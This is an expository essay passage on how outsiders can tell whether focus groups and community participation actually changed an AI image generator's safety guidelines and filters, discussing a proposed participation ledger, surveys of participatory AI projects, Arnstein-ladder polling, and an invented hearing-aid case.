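Suppose a focus group asks a company to stop its image model from drawing blind people in blindfolds, and the next version no longer does. The company may have already planned the change, or read the same complaint in a newspaper. It may also have asked the group only about problems it knew how to fix. Microsoft's 2025 update to its pictures of disabled people is ambiguous for similar reasons.

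A mismatch between a group's request and the company's decision is not conclusive either. A group may ask for a strict filter, fail to get it, and still persuade the company to abandon a looser filter than the one it adopts.

An outsider needs to know what the company would have done without the group. The simplest way to find out is for the company to write down its plans before the first session and leave a dated copy with an auditor. The group then gets no credit for recommendations that were already in the plan. This comparison is only as reliable as the plan, since a company that wanted to look responsive could leave out changes it was about to make.

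An experiment would be more convincing. Suppose several groups produce 40 recommendations between them. An auditor picks 20 at random to send to the company and holds back the other 20 for three months. If, during that time, the company adopts 11 of the recommendations it received and 7 of those it has not seen, it would probably have adopted about 7 of the first 20 anyway. The groups would then account for about 4 of the 11 adoptions, and with numbers this small, even that difference could be chance. Because holding back a recommendation can delay a repair, the auditor should leave urgent ones out of the experiment.

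Comparing harms is less rigorous but needs no delay. If a filter gets much better at catching the mistake a focus group complained about, but no better at catching similar mistakes that nobody raised, a general improvement in the technology probably doesn't explain the change. The company could still have had its own reasons for working on that mistake.

### A ledger of who changed what

Most of this evidence disappears unless somebody records it at the time. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), Rashid Mushkani, the Montréal researcher who designed the formula for scoring complaints, proposes a Participation Ledger to keep this record. The ledger is a database that connects each contribution from the public to the changes that followed and to tests of those changes.

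The entry for each contribution lists the contributor's role, what they consented to, what the organisers paid, how long the organisers may keep the material, and what others may use it for. A community group could allow its prompts to be used for testing but not for training. When engineers change the system, they have to list the contributions that led to the change and attach a test that anyone with access can repeat on later versions.

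Mushkani illustrates this with an imaginary planning workshop. Participants notice that pictures of a waterfront promenade lack continuous paths for wheelchairs. A facilitator records the prompt and the complaint, and engineers change the instructions to require ramps and paths. The test uses a fixed set of prompts and a scoring guide that the participants wrote. Version 1 of the model passes but version 2 fails, so everyone can see that the update undid the repair.

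Enforcement works through "capability vouchers". In the example, the facilitator, acting as the community's steward, issues a voucher that pauses image generation in the planning tool until the engineers fix the problem and the test passes again. The voucher binds only an organisation that has agreed to honour it, through a contract or software that blocks a failed version. A city could use a voucher to stop using a generator in its own consultations, but it could not make the developer withdraw the model elsewhere.

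Contributors earn "participation credits" as payment, and each organisation decides what a credit is worth. In the example, the people who contributed the wheelchair test earn a credit when it detects the fault in version 2. This would reward people for as long as their tests remain useful, whereas focus group participants are usually paid once for their time. It could also tempt people to submit many poor tests, so Mushkani suggests caps and quality checks.

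The ledger does not prove that a focus group influenced a decision. It records what engineers claim to have changed and why, and they could leave out an awkward contribution or credit a group for something they had already planned. Each entry has a digital fingerprint that makes later tampering detectable but doesn't verify the original claim. Mushkani partly addresses this by letting community stewards co-sign changes. Adding the company's plans from before the first session would also help. The record could also expose participants, since it links people to complaints and sometimes to sensitive facts about their identity.

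Nobody has yet reported using the ledger in a working system. Mushkani wrote a data format for it, checked that sample entries fit the format, and compared the required fields with public documents from four urban AI projects. None of the projects fully documented its participation. All were vague about consent, and only one stated its payment terms. Three partly explained how contributions led to changes, and the fourth did not explain this. Mushkani had co-written papers on three of the four projects, so even researchers who care about this kind of record often fail to keep it.

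### How often do projects report what changed?

There seems to be no good figure for how many participatory AI projects report an outcome. The broadest recent survey, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), catalogues 131 projects from around the world but does not count how many did. It notes that projects tend to describe people's influence on decisions in narrative form, which is hard to verify.

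The catalogue does show where participation takes place. A project could appear under several stages.

| Stage | Projects with documented participation |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 of 131 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Collecting data | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Training the model | 16 |
| Developing the model | 9 |

These figures probably make the field look better than it is, because the catalogue includes only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions. That excludes many ordinary consultations. The catalogue is also incomplete and favours projects with good websites in English or German. It records only 29 end dates, though 79 of the projects were still active.

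In *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, Magana Arango and Shilton examined 95 projects, most of them drawn from an earlier review, and found that only 57 described their methods in much detail. An outsider has little hope of learning what difference participants made in the other 38. Some evidence also disappeared during the research. Colombia's AI policy website, for example, went offline after a change of government, so anyone assessing a project should save copies of its documents early.

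Mushkani suggests that every project should record at least the stage at which people took part, who they were, which decisions they influenced, and how their input reached those decisions. The catalogue treats a claim of participation without these details as insufficiently documented. The same rule would suit a company's announcement that it "worked with communities" on its image generator.

### Asking the participants

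Participants know things that are never written down, such as whether anybody answered their objections. Since 1999, Keiron Bailey and Ted Grossardt, who run public meetings on planning and transport, have shown audiences Arnstein's ladder and asked which rung describes public involvement now and which would be ideal. People answer anonymously on electronic keypads and see the results immediately. The difference between the two answers is called the "Arnstein gap".

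*The Arnstein Gap* (Bailey and Grossardt, 2025) reports more than 8,000 responses from 24 countries since 2005. Over 96% chose partnership, the sixth rung, as the ideal. Average ratings of people's actual experience were usually between 2.8 and 3.4, around informing, the third rung, and about three rungs below the ideal.

| Place | Experienced rung | Gap to partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Most meetings | 2.8–3.4 on average | 2.6–3.2 |
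| Bucharest and Bogotá, about 50 people each | 2.2 on average | 3.8 |
| Vienna, about 60 people | 4 was the most common answer | Just over 2 |

Formal rights did not seem to affect the answers. Colombia's constitution gives citizens unusually strong rights to participate, yet people in Bogotá gave one of the lowest scores. Some blamed a particular mayor.

The near-unanimity about partnership deserves some caution because the respondents had all come to a meeting or conference, and many were planners, academics or students. "Partnership" is also a more appealing word than "placation" or "manipulation", and may sound more reasonable than "citizen control". Averaging the rungs assumes that they are evenly spaced, which Arnstein never claimed. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that people who criticise consultation want to run everything themselves.

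Officials do not always welcome the question. Bailey and Grossardt quote Wood, a graduate researcher who wanted to run a similar survey about a streetcar project in Kansas City. City officials asked him to remove the lower half of the ladder, and when he refused, they would not let him conduct the survey at a public meeting. He found another way to ask, and 74 of 87 respondents chose partnership.

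A poll like this measures how much power people think they have. Participants may feel ignored because nobody told them their comments changed a filter, or feel influential because the staff were attentive. Polling a focus group on image safety twice would therefore be worthwhile, once after the last session and again after the company has reported what it did. Asking about each decision separately would give more useful answers than asking about the project as a whole. The company's staff should answer too, since Bailey and Grossardt found that some professionals rate public involvement more highly than the public does.

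### An invented case

In this invented example, a company invites 30 people who wear hearing aids to assess its new image generator before launch. They make 12 recommendations. The company adds seven to its safety guideline, and two of those also change the output filter. None of the 12 affects the release.

The company could announce that it had adopted seven of the twelve recommendations, or 58%. But an auditor has the draft guideline from before the sessions, and it already contained three of those seven, so at most four came from the participants.

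There is better evidence that the focus group shaped the two filter changes. Neither was in the company's plans. The old filter blocked 50 of 500 pictures with a hearing aid drawn in the wrong place, and the new one blocks 350. For 500 pictures of people with badly drawn hands, a problem nobody had mentioned, the number blocked rose from 40 to 45.

With one added right, the participants would elect five delegates, and before each launch the company would have to negotiate with them over any objections to the guideline, the filter or the launch itself. The company could not launch until the two sides agreed. This copies the rule that Philadelphia's residents won for Model Cities plans.

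| Decision | Rung at first | What changed at first | Rung with the added right |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm | Consultation | Seven recommendations adopted, at most four because of the group | Partnership until launch |
| Test prompts | None | Nothing | None |
| Training data | None | Nothing, because the model was already trained | None |
| Output filter and threshold | Consultation | Two changes, probably because of the group | Partnership until launch |
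| Usage policy | None | Nothing | None |
| Release | None | Nothing, and the launch went ahead on the planned day | Partnership |
| Changes after release | None | Nothing | None |

The delegates can block only the launch, but this right also strengthens their position on the guideline and the filter, because the company cannot launch while they object to either. Their place on Arnstein's ladder changes as soon as the company signs the agreement, even if nobody has objected yet.

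The delegates' actions determine whether the outcome changes. Suppose they challenge the five recommendations the company had refused. After three weeks of talks, the company puts two of them into the guideline, and one of these also changes the filter. The delegates drop the other three after their own engineer confirms that these would block too many good pictures. The guideline now includes nine recommendations, the filter has three changes, and the launch is three weeks late.

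The company had already refused the two late additions in writing, so they are stronger evidence of influence than any of the first seven. If the delegates had instead dropped all five, they would have had the same authority, but the delay would have been their only further visible influence.

The added right applies only before a launch, so the company could still loosen the filter a week later without asking anyone.
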